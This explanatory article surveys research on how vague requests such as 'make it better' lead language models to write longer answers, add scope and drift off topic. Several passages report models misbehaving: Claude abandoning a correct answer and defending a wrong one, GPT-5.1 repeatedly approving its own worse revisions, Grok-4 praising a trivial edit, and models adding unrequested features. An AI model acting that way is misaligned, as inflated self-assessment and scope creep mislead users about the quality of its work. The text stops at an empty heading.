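# Why vague instructions such as "be more helpful" push language models toward longer, off-topic answers

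## What is a vague instruction, and where does a model meet one?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Users often ask an assistant to revise an answer, and sometimes they write only "improve this" or "be more helpful". Such a request is vague because it doesn't specify what should change about the answer. Making the answer more accurate, shorter, or easier for a beginner to follow could each count as an improvement. A common complaint is that the assistant just writes more, and that some of what it adds is about things the user never raised.

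Vague criteria also appear earlier, during training. The people who compare the model's answers and the programs that grade them rely on words like "helpful." Their ratings shape how the model later answers all users, including those who ask precise questions.

### How a company makes an assistant

In pre-training, developers train a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What's the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because similar questions are likely to appear together in its training text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the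 later stages of training, gives a longer example. A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush's name, then mentioned the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Nobody had asked that model to be helpful, so a model can go off topic without a vague instruction.

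In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers continue the same next-token training, but only on examples that pair a request with a good reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote the kind of replies the company wanted, and the researchers trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with such replies.

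Preference training comes next. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for the sort of answer the contractors tended to prefer. The technical literature calls the assistant itself the policy. A policy is a distribution over possible answers, which means that for any prompt it makes some answers likely and others unlikely. The policy wrote answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

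Instruction tuning gives the model a particular reply to imitate. RLHF, as Lambert explains, works on whole responses and teaches the model what a better response looks like, which makes it useful for qualities people can recognise but struggle to write down. The reward model's score therefore reflects whatever "better" meant to the people who ranked the responses. Each ranking records which answer a person preferred, but not why. If a contractor preferred an answer because it was correct, and it was also the longer of the two, that one ranking doesn't show whether correctness or length was the reason.

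Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more in 2026, while one by a strong AI model costs less than a cent, so developers now leave much of the grading to language models. An LLM judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, a user's question and one or more answers, and returns a score or picks a winner. Researchers use judges to test finished models and to supply scores during training. Some judges work from a rubric, a list of separate and usually weighted criteria. Lambert includes a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its first item requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a judge can check without deciding what makes an answer helpful.

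### Where "helpful" stays undefined

Vague instructions are most visible in the user's own requests. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) wrote deliberately vague requests for *Another Turn, Better Output?*, a study of repeated revision. Each request told the model that its idea, code or solution "can be better", and ended with "Improve it", "Make it better" or "Refine it". Their specific requests named a direction, such as making an idea "more practical and feasible" or rewriting code for maximum speed. Even these set no length, so a request can be precise about one property without specifying the others.

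Real users also leave out a lot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window, and they conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. The model has to fill in the rest, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how well models do this. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the prompt, and checked whether the answers met them anyway. Models often met the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance on these requirements was more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. Writing every requirement into a single prompt lowered performance, because models handled the long, complicated prompt badly. Some vagueness is therefore normal and often harmless.

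*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. These examples draw a sensible line between useful and unwanted extras, but they describe what Anthropic intends, and the document acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

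A model also meets vague instructions through human raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers did not try to define "helpful" and mostly let the workers interpret it "as they see fit". The workers' choices later matched the researchers' own about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

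Raters did receive some guidance on length, though. Bai and colleagues linked their task to a page of fuller instructions, which explained that a person with a practical question just wants a concise response and warned against "irrelevant chatter". In one worked example, a user wanted to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Bai and colleagues criticised a friendly reply that asked for a fuller description of the pets, because the assistant could start helping without one. Ouyang and colleagues listed "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behaviour, but that list comes from the instructions for the final evaluation of their models. The instructions changed during the project, and while the contractors were labelling training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

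The last place a model meets a vague instruction is the prompt it receives when it acts as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a widely copied set of such prompts. In the version that Lambert reprints, the judge must decide which of two assistants answers the question better, considering "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It must also not let length influence its decision. These instructions are in some tension, because depth and detail normally take more words, and the prompt contains no rule for telling necessary length from padding.

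Later prompts have kept much of this wording. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses the same six factors and the same instruction to ignore length, but asks for a yes-or-no decision on whether an answer succeeded. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines helpfulness for its judge, but partly in terms of "depth of insight" and "practical utility", which also need defining. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) uses a vague standard directly in training. In one method, a judge rates the "overall quality" of each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, considering accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness, and that rating is the reward. Another method replaces the general question with a rubric written for each prompt.

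The word "better" doesn't specify how long an answer should be, so each judge or dataset can apply a different standard. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 LLM judges compare them, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers excluded two judges that were too easily swayed by the order of the answers. Among the other 19, two judges that picked different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one pair about home workouts, the 19 judges split eight to eleven over the better answer, yet all of them rated the same answer as more specific. The judges mostly agreed on how the answers differed but gave those differences different weights. They also disagreed somewhat about substance. When they picked different winners, they agreed only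 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. The reference labels in the collection varied too. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another.

### The Lagos and Berlin example

An invented example helps separate the things that can go wrong. A user asks for the time difference between Lagos and Berlin in January. The assistant replies that there is none, because both cities are then one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC+1). This is about as close as possible to a minimal sufficient answer, meaning the shortest answer that is correct, clear and enough for the person asking. The user then writes "be more helpful". The assistant repeats its answer and adds the material in the table.

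| Addition in the longer answer | What kind of addition it is |
|---|---|
| From late March, Berlin is one hour ahead of Lagos | Useful if the user's plans run into spring; a small scope expansion |
| The exact rules for changing the clocks in Germany, and the fact that Nigeria does not change them | Scope expansion |
| Calendar apps that convert between time zones | Scope expansion |
| Advice on punctuality, agendas and small talk in international meetings | Topic drift |
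| A closing sentence which repeats that there is no difference in January | Length inflation and nothing else |

Length inflation is growth in an answer beyond what the request needs. The repeated sentence is the purest case, since it adds nothing new. Scope expansion means adding related material or help that the user did not request, while still answering the original question. The clock rules and the calendar apps are examples, because they concern time zones and the user can still find the answer above them. Topic drift means the content moves away from the question. The advice on small talk does this, since it would read the same for any other two cities and has no bearing on what time it is in either.

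These categories overlap. Most scope expansion also inflates the length, but drift does not have to, because an assistant could replace the sentence about UTC+1 with an equally short one about agendas. Whether a remark is useful is a separate question, and the answer depends on the person asking. The remark about late March may well belong in the minimal sufficient answer for somebody arranging a weekly call that will run until June, but it is surplus for somebody phoning a cousin tonight, in January. A model can't tell from the words "be more helpful" which of these people is asking.

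Even a short answer can include unrequested material. Lambert gives Tülu 3, a model trained with RLHF and related methods, the unfinished sentence about the president in 2006. The model names Bush and then adds the dates of both his terms. Lambert calls the reply concise, which is fair compared with the base model's rambling output, but nobody asked for the dates. Few readers would object to one extra sentence like that, so a strict count of unrequested material will always include some additions that people are glad to have.

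### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that vague instructions make models long-winded and send them off topic combines three claims. One is that the answers get longer. Counting words before and after a revision tests this, but does not show whether the reader needed the extra words.

Another claim is that the answers go off topic, which a word count can't show. In the Lagos example, all five additions make the answer longer, but only the advice on meetings is off topic. Testing for drift means comparing the content of the new answer with the question. Comparing it with the first answer can mislead, because a revision may change a poor first answer a great deal and end up closer to what the user asked.

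The claim about cause is the hardest to establish. A model might write more whenever a user asks for a revision, however precise the request. Its training might also have made it wordy in general, so that "be more helpful" only reveals an existing habit. To isolate the effect of vagueness, a researcher has to give the same model the same first answer and compare how it responds to a vague request and a precise one. Testing the effect of vagueness in training would mean training two copies of a model identically except for the standard that the raters or judges apply. Old training records cannot easily replace that test. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers had a written warning against needless chatter in 2022, so if a model trained on their choices turned out to be wordy, an undefined idea of helpfulness would probably not be the whole explanation.

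## What do models do when told only to improve an answer?

Javaji and colleagues tested their vague and specific requests on 50 tasks in each of three areas: developing scientific ideas from a keyword, solving data-science problems in code, and solving olympiad-level mathematics problems chosen for their difficulty. They gave the tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

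On the first turn, the model answered the task. On each of the next eleven turns, it received its previous answer and the same one-line instruction for revising it. Three of the instructions were vague ("improve", "make it better" and "refine"). The specific instructions were to make ideas more novel or more practical, to make code faster or more readable, and to give more detail on each step of a mathematical solution or use an alternative method.

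### How much the answers grew

Javaji and colleagues measured changes in length with a growth factor, G(t)/G(1), where G(t) is the length of the answer at turn t, counted in lines for code and in words for everything else. A program that starts at 5 lines and ends at 200 has a growth factor of 40. Large factors are easy to reach when the first answer is very short. Because the published figures are averages over tasks, a few tiny programs that grew large could account for a good part of them.

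The table shows the average growth by turn 12 for the two models whose code grew most.

| Request, repeated eleven times | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Code: improve, make better or refine | 24 to 44 times | 22 to 34 times |
| Code: more speed or readability | about 10 to 15 times | about 8 to 11 times |
| Mathematics: improve, make better or refine | 1.4 to 3.3 times | 1.6 to 3.8 times |
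| Mathematics: use an alternative method | 1.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Mathematics: elaborate on each step | 6.2 times | 37.9 times |

In code, the vague requests produced roughly two to four times as much growth as the specific ones. The other two models' code grew less. When the request was to improve the code or make it better, both produced four to five times as many lines. Llama's code grew almost as much, 4.2 times, when the request was for readability.

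Few people ask for eleven revisions, so the early turns matter more for ordinary use. After a single "make it better", Claude's code was 2.5 times as long and GPT-OSS-20B's was 6.9 times as long. After a single request for readability, their code was 1.4 and 4.4 times as long, respectively. Most of Claude's growth came over the next three turns. By turn 5 its programs were 44 times their original length, and they stayed around that size.

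The results for mathematics were quite different. After one vague request, the solutions of Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed at about their original length, and even after eleven, average growth did not exceed 3.8 times in any model. In all four models, the instruction to elaborate led to more growth than any vague request. This is unsurprising, because asking for "more detail" on every step effectively asks for a longer solution.

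Ideas also got longer under specific requests. The first prompt set a limit of 100 to 200 words, but later prompts didn't repeat it. When the instruction was to make the ideas more novel and surprising, Llama's final ideas were over 16 times as long as its first ones, and Claude's were 4.2 times as long.

A precise request can therefore make an answer much longer if the quality it names takes more words to provide. The results for code support the common complaint about vague requests, at least for two of the models, but the results for mathematics don't.

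### Did the extra text make the answers better?

Code mostly did not get better when models were told only to improve it. The stronger models passed the most tests on turn 1, before anyone had asked for an improvement. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by turn 4. Javaji and colleagues describe this as a failure of vague refinement. But their most striking example, in which Claude starts from a pass rate of 90%, comes from the conversations that asked for speed, so the drop was evidently not confined to vague requests.

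Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated each program for readability and for "pragmatism", meaning whether its scale suited the problem. Claude's pragmatism score fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10 under the request for speed. Under the request for readability, GPT-OSS-20B's readability score rose from 8.64 to 9.10, although its code grew about elevenfold. So a model given a specific request could improve the quality requested and still write a much longer program.

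A model told to improve an answer may have little to fix. In one conversation about labelling the axis of a chart, Llama's first program passed its tests. After one "make it better", the program still passed, but its pragmatism score had dropped from 7 to 2. Over the following turns, Llama kept reducing the running time by tiny amounts, though nobody had complained about speed. It broke the program twice, once by leaving a piece of text unclosed, and later repaired it.

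Mathematics again showed the opposite trend. Across all the instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% on turn 1 to 45.2% on turn 12, and Llama's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. The instruction to elaborate worked best by far, with final accuracies between 74% and 82% for three of the models, so in this case the longest answers were also the most accurate. But Llama also reached about 44% when told only to "make it better".

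These accuracy figures may be unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B is the smallest of the models, yet its 82% beat Claude's 76% on problems chosen for being hard. A Gemini model graded all twelve attempts together, with the correct solution in view, which might have led it to give too much credit. But it used the same procedure for every instruction, so generous grading doesn't obviously explain why elaboration did better than the rest.

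A model could also reach a correct answer and then abandon it within a single conversation. In one case, Claude had to find the threshold at which a certain kind of number network becomes connected, and was repeatedly asked to "improve" its solution. It gave the correct answer, 14, from turn 3 to turn 6, but switched to 15 on turn 7 and defended that for the rest of the conversation.

When models revised ideas, they often repeated themselves more as they wrote more. Javaji and colleagues counted how many of the two- and three-word phrases in each answer had not appeared earlier in the conversation. By turn 12, fewer than one in ten of Llama's phrases were new, whichever instruction it received. Claude kept producing new phrases, but its ideas could become less feasible as they became more novel. Its first idea on the keyword "ocean currents" was a swarm of tiny sensors that would follow the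 currents and map them. After one request for something more novel and surprising, Claude replaced the sensors with engineered microbes. By turn 4 the idea involved editing the history of the ocean, and by turn 12 Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The judge's score for feasibility fell from 5 to 1 within three turns and never recovered.

That is the most extreme departure from a starting point in the paper, and it came from Claude following a specific request eleven times in a row.

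### Was vagueness the cause?

For code, the difference between vague and specific requests is large, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. Javaji and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and instruction separately, so the vague and specific conversations did not begin from the same first answers. Having 50 tasks should reduce this problem, but the growth factors are still measured from different starting lengths.

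A bigger problem is that the researchers, as a deliberate stress test, never showed the models the task again after turn 1. A Python script with no question attached could belong to a quick exercise or to a company's billing system, and a model that treats it as the second has some reason to add error handling and configuration options. The programs also had to pass tests written for the original problem, and a model could easily make a change that fails them without the problem in its context. In an ordinary chat the user's question stays in view, so both the growth and the loss of correctness might well be smaller.

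The paper has two versions of its vague instructions. In the main text, they begin with the remark that the work "can be better", but in the appendix, in a section labeled as giving the exact strings, they begin with the remark that it "is good". The first wording implies that something is wrong, while the second may encourage a model to keep everything it has and add to it. A reader can't tell from the paper which wording produced the results.

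Both specific requests for code used the verb "refactor", which means restructuring code without changing what it does, while the vague requests did not. A request to refactor gives a model little reason to add features, so the verb alone could explain part of the smaller growth. A cleaner test would compare "improve this code" with "improve the speed of this code".

None of the tested instructions contained the word "helpful". Assuming that "be more helpful" works the same way would be risky, because even the three near-synonyms tested had different effects. Claude's code grew 24-fold under "improve" and 44-fold under "refine", but with GPT-OSS-20B, "refine" produced the least growth of the three.

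Revision itself may also cause some of the damage, however the user words the request. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a study of how earlier mistakes influence a model's later reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B became gradually less accurate as it refined its own answers, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy. A bad draft stays in the model's context and makes the next attempt more like it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a milder problem. Over up to five rounds of self-revision on a set of test questions, models gained almost nothing after the first pass.

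Models seem to add unnecessary code even when the requirements are fairly clear. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gave coding agents (models that write and run programs with little supervision) 36 problems to solve in stages, building on their own earlier work. The problems specified how each program should behave but left its internal design to the agent. The share of redundant code rose as the agents went on, and it rose faster than in a sample of software projects maintained by people. Better prompts made the initial code cleaner but did not stop its quality from declining.

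### "Write better code" with the question still in view

One of these doubts doesn't apply to a programmer's informal experiment in January 2025, because the original question stayed in the conversation. The programmer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that would take a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The model wrote a correct program that ran in 657 milliseconds. The programmer then replied "write better code" four times.

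The four new versions ran about 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 100 times as fast as the original, although the second had to be fixed by hand before it would work. By the last version, the program also sent performance figures to a monitoring system, shut down gracefully if someone forced it to quit, and displayed its results in a decorated table. Those features make sense for a commercial service but are pointless for a puzzle. The programmer wanted only a faster method but never mentioned speed. The model made the program faster, but it also added several other things that people can mean by "better" software.

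In a second conversation, the programmer used standing instructions to define "fully optimized", rule out any code that the problem did not need, and threaten the model with a $100 fine. The model's first program was more concise than in the earlier conversation and ran 59 times as fast as the original. After further requests to optimise it, the speed fell to 9 times the original and then rose to 65 times. The model also introduced a method of adding up digits that works only for hexadecimal numbers and gives wrong sums for decimal ones.

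This is one small problem with one conversation of each kind, so it can't show how often either outcome occurs. It does show that a model can add unrequested features when it has the full question, and that a version with surplus features can still be much better in the way the user cared about, which a line count wouldn't measure.

### Do newer models know when to stop?

The four models that Javaji and colleagues tested are old by the standards of late 2026. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave a similarly open request to six models, mostly from late 2025, but had each one rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before the user's first message. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a version and tried it out in test conversations. It could then adopt the new version and start another round, or declare that it had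 finished. In one condition, the model was told to create a better version of itself and left to decide what "better" meant. Each model did this three times, normally with a limit of 20 rounds.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after one or two rounds every time. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400. Grok-4 kept adding worthy causes to a list of values, and in one round its only revision was the words "health literacy", which it called "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o's prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, even in a run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. So the models responded to the same undefined "better" in at least three ways: stopping, adding text, or replacing words while keeping the length about the same.

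Stroganov then checked a sample of the revisions from five of the models. Each model answered test questions under an old prompt and its replacement, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4o's revisions produced no winner in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, the older prompt won eight comparisons and the newer one three, with seven undecided. The judge repeatedly preferred the older prompt's answers because they were more concise and focused. Claude Opus 4.5's revisions won seven of ten comparisons, but most of those wins came from the first step, when the alternative was no prompt.

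The samples are small, and results for system prompts may not apply to answers given to users. With GPT-5.1, however, the longer prompts did lead to wordier answers, and the model kept approving them.

In another condition, Stroganov told the models that they had no goal and could do what they liked, which is even less specific than asking for something better. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs, compared with 7 of 18 when the task was to improve. Grok-4 stopped in all three of its runs without a goal and in none of the runs where it was supposed to become better. This suggests that a lack of detail isn't enough to keep a model adding. A request to improve implies that the present version isn't good enough, and that pressure may matter as much as the lack of a definition of "better".

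Repeated revision can also stop changing a text after a few rounds. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They asked for clarity, coherence, conciseness and good scientific writing, banned new information, and told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be. With the randomness in the model's output set to zero, the first revision changed about 6% of an abstract on average and the tenth changed almost nothing. The model eventually returned every abstract word for word, after 2.6 rounds on average. A Gemini judge scored ten of the abstracts, and their average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 5 out of 5.

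This experiment did not test a vague prompt, so it can't show which part of the prompt made the difference. Naming the desired qualities may have helped, but the ban on new information would prevent most scope expansion by itself, and the permission to change nothing let the model stop revising. Abstracts also have a conventional length, which a model has seen many times. The experiment does show that repeatedly asking a model to revise its own text need not make it longer.

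### When the first message is vague

Users can be just as vague in their first message, typing only "help" or "it doesn't work." *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) includes such messages in YapBench, a collection of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty of the prompts are unclear or empty of content, 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

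For each prompt the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer and counted its characters. A model's score on that prompt is its excess length:

excess = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the model's reply and B is the length of the minimal answer. A reply shorter than the minimal answer scores zero. One prompt asks for a command that counts the lines in a file, which takes 14 characters. A reply that adds two sentences of explanation takes 173, so its excess is 159. The standard is strict. If the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0", then "0°C" is two characters too long.

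Borisov and colleagues tested 76 systems, counting some models twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. They took the median excess in each of three categories and averaged the medians for an overall score. The table shows some of the category medians, in characters.

| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | One-line coding request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
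| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Coding requests had the highest median surplus text of the three categories in 50 of the 76 systems, against 16 for unclear messages and 10 for factual questions. The coding requests were very clear, which suggests that vagueness was not the main trigger for surplus text, although unclear messages did draw more of it than factual questions in 48 systems. Much of the excess on coding requests was explanation and formatting around a correct command. When asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the command and then added a guide to its output, a sample of that output and several variations.

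Some models depart from this pattern. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 added only about 20 characters to a line of code but around 200 to an unclear message, so most of their added text did come when the prompt lacked information. GPT-4o showed the opposite. Comparisons across categories are rough, because a request for code and a stray emoji differ in much more than clarity.

The category of unclear messages also mixes openers such as "help", "error" and "fix this" with punctuation, emoji, random typing, bare numbers and the word "thanks". The published median covers all sixty prompts, so it doesn't show how models respond to "help" in particular. The excess is often modest, too. For eleven of the systems, the median on these prompts was 137 to 142 characters, or about two sentences. A polite request for more information could account for most of that, since the minimal answer may be as short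 as "Please rephrase."

Age and capability don't explain the differences well either. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had the lowest overall excess, dates from 2023. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21). Borisov and colleagues conclude that surplus text comes from the later stages of training, not from ability. Their data fit that explanation, but they did not train any models to test it.

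Some replies to unclear messages went well beyond two sentences. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash produced a short encyclopedia-style entry covering Douglas Adams, the metal molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the asterisk. When the prompt was "1", DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning mentioned the option of asking what the user meant, but continued, "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information". The reply explained that 1 is the first natural number and is neither prime nor composite. Borisov and colleagues had sent no system prompt, so that instruction did not come from them.

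A model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it produced an answer, and the same idea about being helpful can lead to a different kind of answer. Olmo 3.1, a model from the research institute Ai2, received the same message, "1". Its reasoning also mentioned a need to be helpful and spent several hundred words on what that might require, but its reply was two short sentences that asked how it could help and invited a question.

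## Do the longer answers leave the topic?

Word counts can't show whether an answer leaves the topic, so researchers have mostly used embeddings, judges' ratings of relevance, and measurements of properties the user did not ask to change.

### How researchers measure drift

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can serve as a vector, an arrow pointing in some direction. Javaji and colleagues calculated how far the answer at turn t had drifted from the first answer:

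drift(t) = 1 − [V(1) · V(t)] / (‖V(1)‖ ‖V(t)‖)

V(1) and V(t) are the vectors for the two answers, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way and rises as they diverge. The formula doesn't include the user's question, so a good correction can score high, and a model that starts off topic and stays there scores low. Changes in subject and style both affect the score, so a value of 0.3 could come from either.

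A judge can compare an answer directly with the question. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read a conversation and two possible replies, then pick the reply that stayed more focused on the thread or declare a tie. This shows which reply was closer to the topic, but not whether either was far from it. The result also depends on what the judge counts as relevant. In the Lagos example, one judge might accept the calendar apps as relevant and another might not.

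Measuring unrequested changes in properties such as length or formality would flag a model that doubles the length of a text when asked only to make it more formal. But it doesn't measure whether the subject changed, so a rewrite on an unrelated subject could get a perfect score.

### What else changes when a user asks for a specific change

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used this last approach to test how well models rewrite a text to order. They described each text by four numbers:

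- reading difficulty, from a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word
- formality, from the mix of nouns, pronouns, verbs and other parts of speech
- lexical diversity, or how far a text runs before its words start to repeat
- length in words

They rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1, using 8,303 extracts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses. On the length scale, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509 words. Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal space".

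Call the original text z₀, the user's target z\*, and the model's rewrite ẑ. The steering error is the distance between the target and the rewrite, ‖z\* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts and scaled each one:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

side effects = (error at right angles to the requested direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the response overshoots or undershoots the change the user wanted, as a fraction of that change. The side-effect score, which the paper calls orthogonality, compares the sideways movement with the total movement. Ideally, both are 0.

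Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 more formal and doesn't mention length. The rewrite is 0.3 more formal and 0.4 longer. It falls 0.1 short on formality, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four properties, for example asking for a longer, more formal text with less diverse language. The words "slightly" and "much" marked small and large changes. In the main comparison of models, the prompt also included an instruction not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward.

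Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest side effects, with a median score of 0.718, which is equivalent to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing random values. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 in Llama-3.1-70B, but side effects improved much less.

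Each request named three properties, so some of the sideways movement reflected in the 0.718 comes from getting the balance between them wrong. A user who wants a much longer and slightly more formal text might get a slightly longer and much more formal one, and that counts as a side effect even though the user mentioned both properties.

A narrower analysis avoids this problem. When users asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. It also did worse on requests that went against this tendency. Its steering error was 0.535 when users wanted difficulty and formality to change in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when they wanted both to change in the same direction. These requests were all specific, so vagueness cannot explain the unrequested changes.

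### Can better prompts or training prevent side effects?

Chang and colleagues tested several prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added concrete instructions, such as using fewer contractions, and stopped telling the model to change nothing else. Telling it to change nothing else reduced side effects slightly but made miscalibration worse. Side effects remained severe under every prompt.

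The next remedy was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, Llama-3.1-8B had a median steering error of 0.404, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt, and a side-effect score of 0.673. The model can therefore produce better rewrites, but seldom does so on the first attempt. After that, no further doubling of the number of versions cut the median error by more than 0.031. The method also needs a numerical target to choose by, and a user who writes "make it better" hasn't given one.

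Finally, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. They simplified the task to reading difficulty and formality, and each training request named only one of them. The table shows average scores on 1,024 requests about texts not used in training.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
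| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

These side-effect scores are not comparable with 0.718, because the task is simpler and the table gives means instead of medians. Training made the model much better at making the requested change, but side effects did not fall. This comparison unfairly favors the untrained model, which copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases and so produced no side effects in them, while the trained model never did this. The last row shows the same trade-off more clearly, since a model can avoid nearly all side effects if it doesn't have to do what the user asked.

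Chang and colleagues also report that training closed the gap in side effects between requests that fit the model's habits and requests that went against them. When both properties had to change, the gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that fit the model's habits. On requests that went against them, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

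### What happened under a deliberately vague request?

In the appendix to the earlier preprint of the same paper, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite a text but "make it higher-quality", or gave a similar instruction from a list. This is a realistic test, since the appendix also collects requests from real chat logs, including "more awesome" and "make X better".

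The researchers expected this prompt to give a rough upper limit on steering error. They plotted its scores but didn't report the exact numbers. The scores would be weak evidence of drift anyway, because they measure the distance to a target that the prompt never mentioned. A model that improved the text in some other sensible way would still get a poor score.

A separate check for unrelated rewrites is more useful. A judge decided whether each rewrite and its original could be versions of the same text. It accepted all 2,048 rewrites made under the vague prompt. It flagged six made under the specific prompt without the instruction to change nothing else, but human reviewers overruled five of those flags.

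This is the most direct evidence here on whether a vague request makes a model leave the topic, and it includes no such cases, but the check was lenient. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B itself, and its instructions required only that the two texts "very broadly discuss the same topics and/or events". An essay with an irrelevant paragraph at the end could easily pass. The 2,048 rewrites came from just 64 texts and a short list of vague phrases, with no randomness in the model's output, so many were probably duplicates. A model rewriting a supplied text also has less opportunity to leave the topic than one answering a question.

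### When answers get longer without saying more

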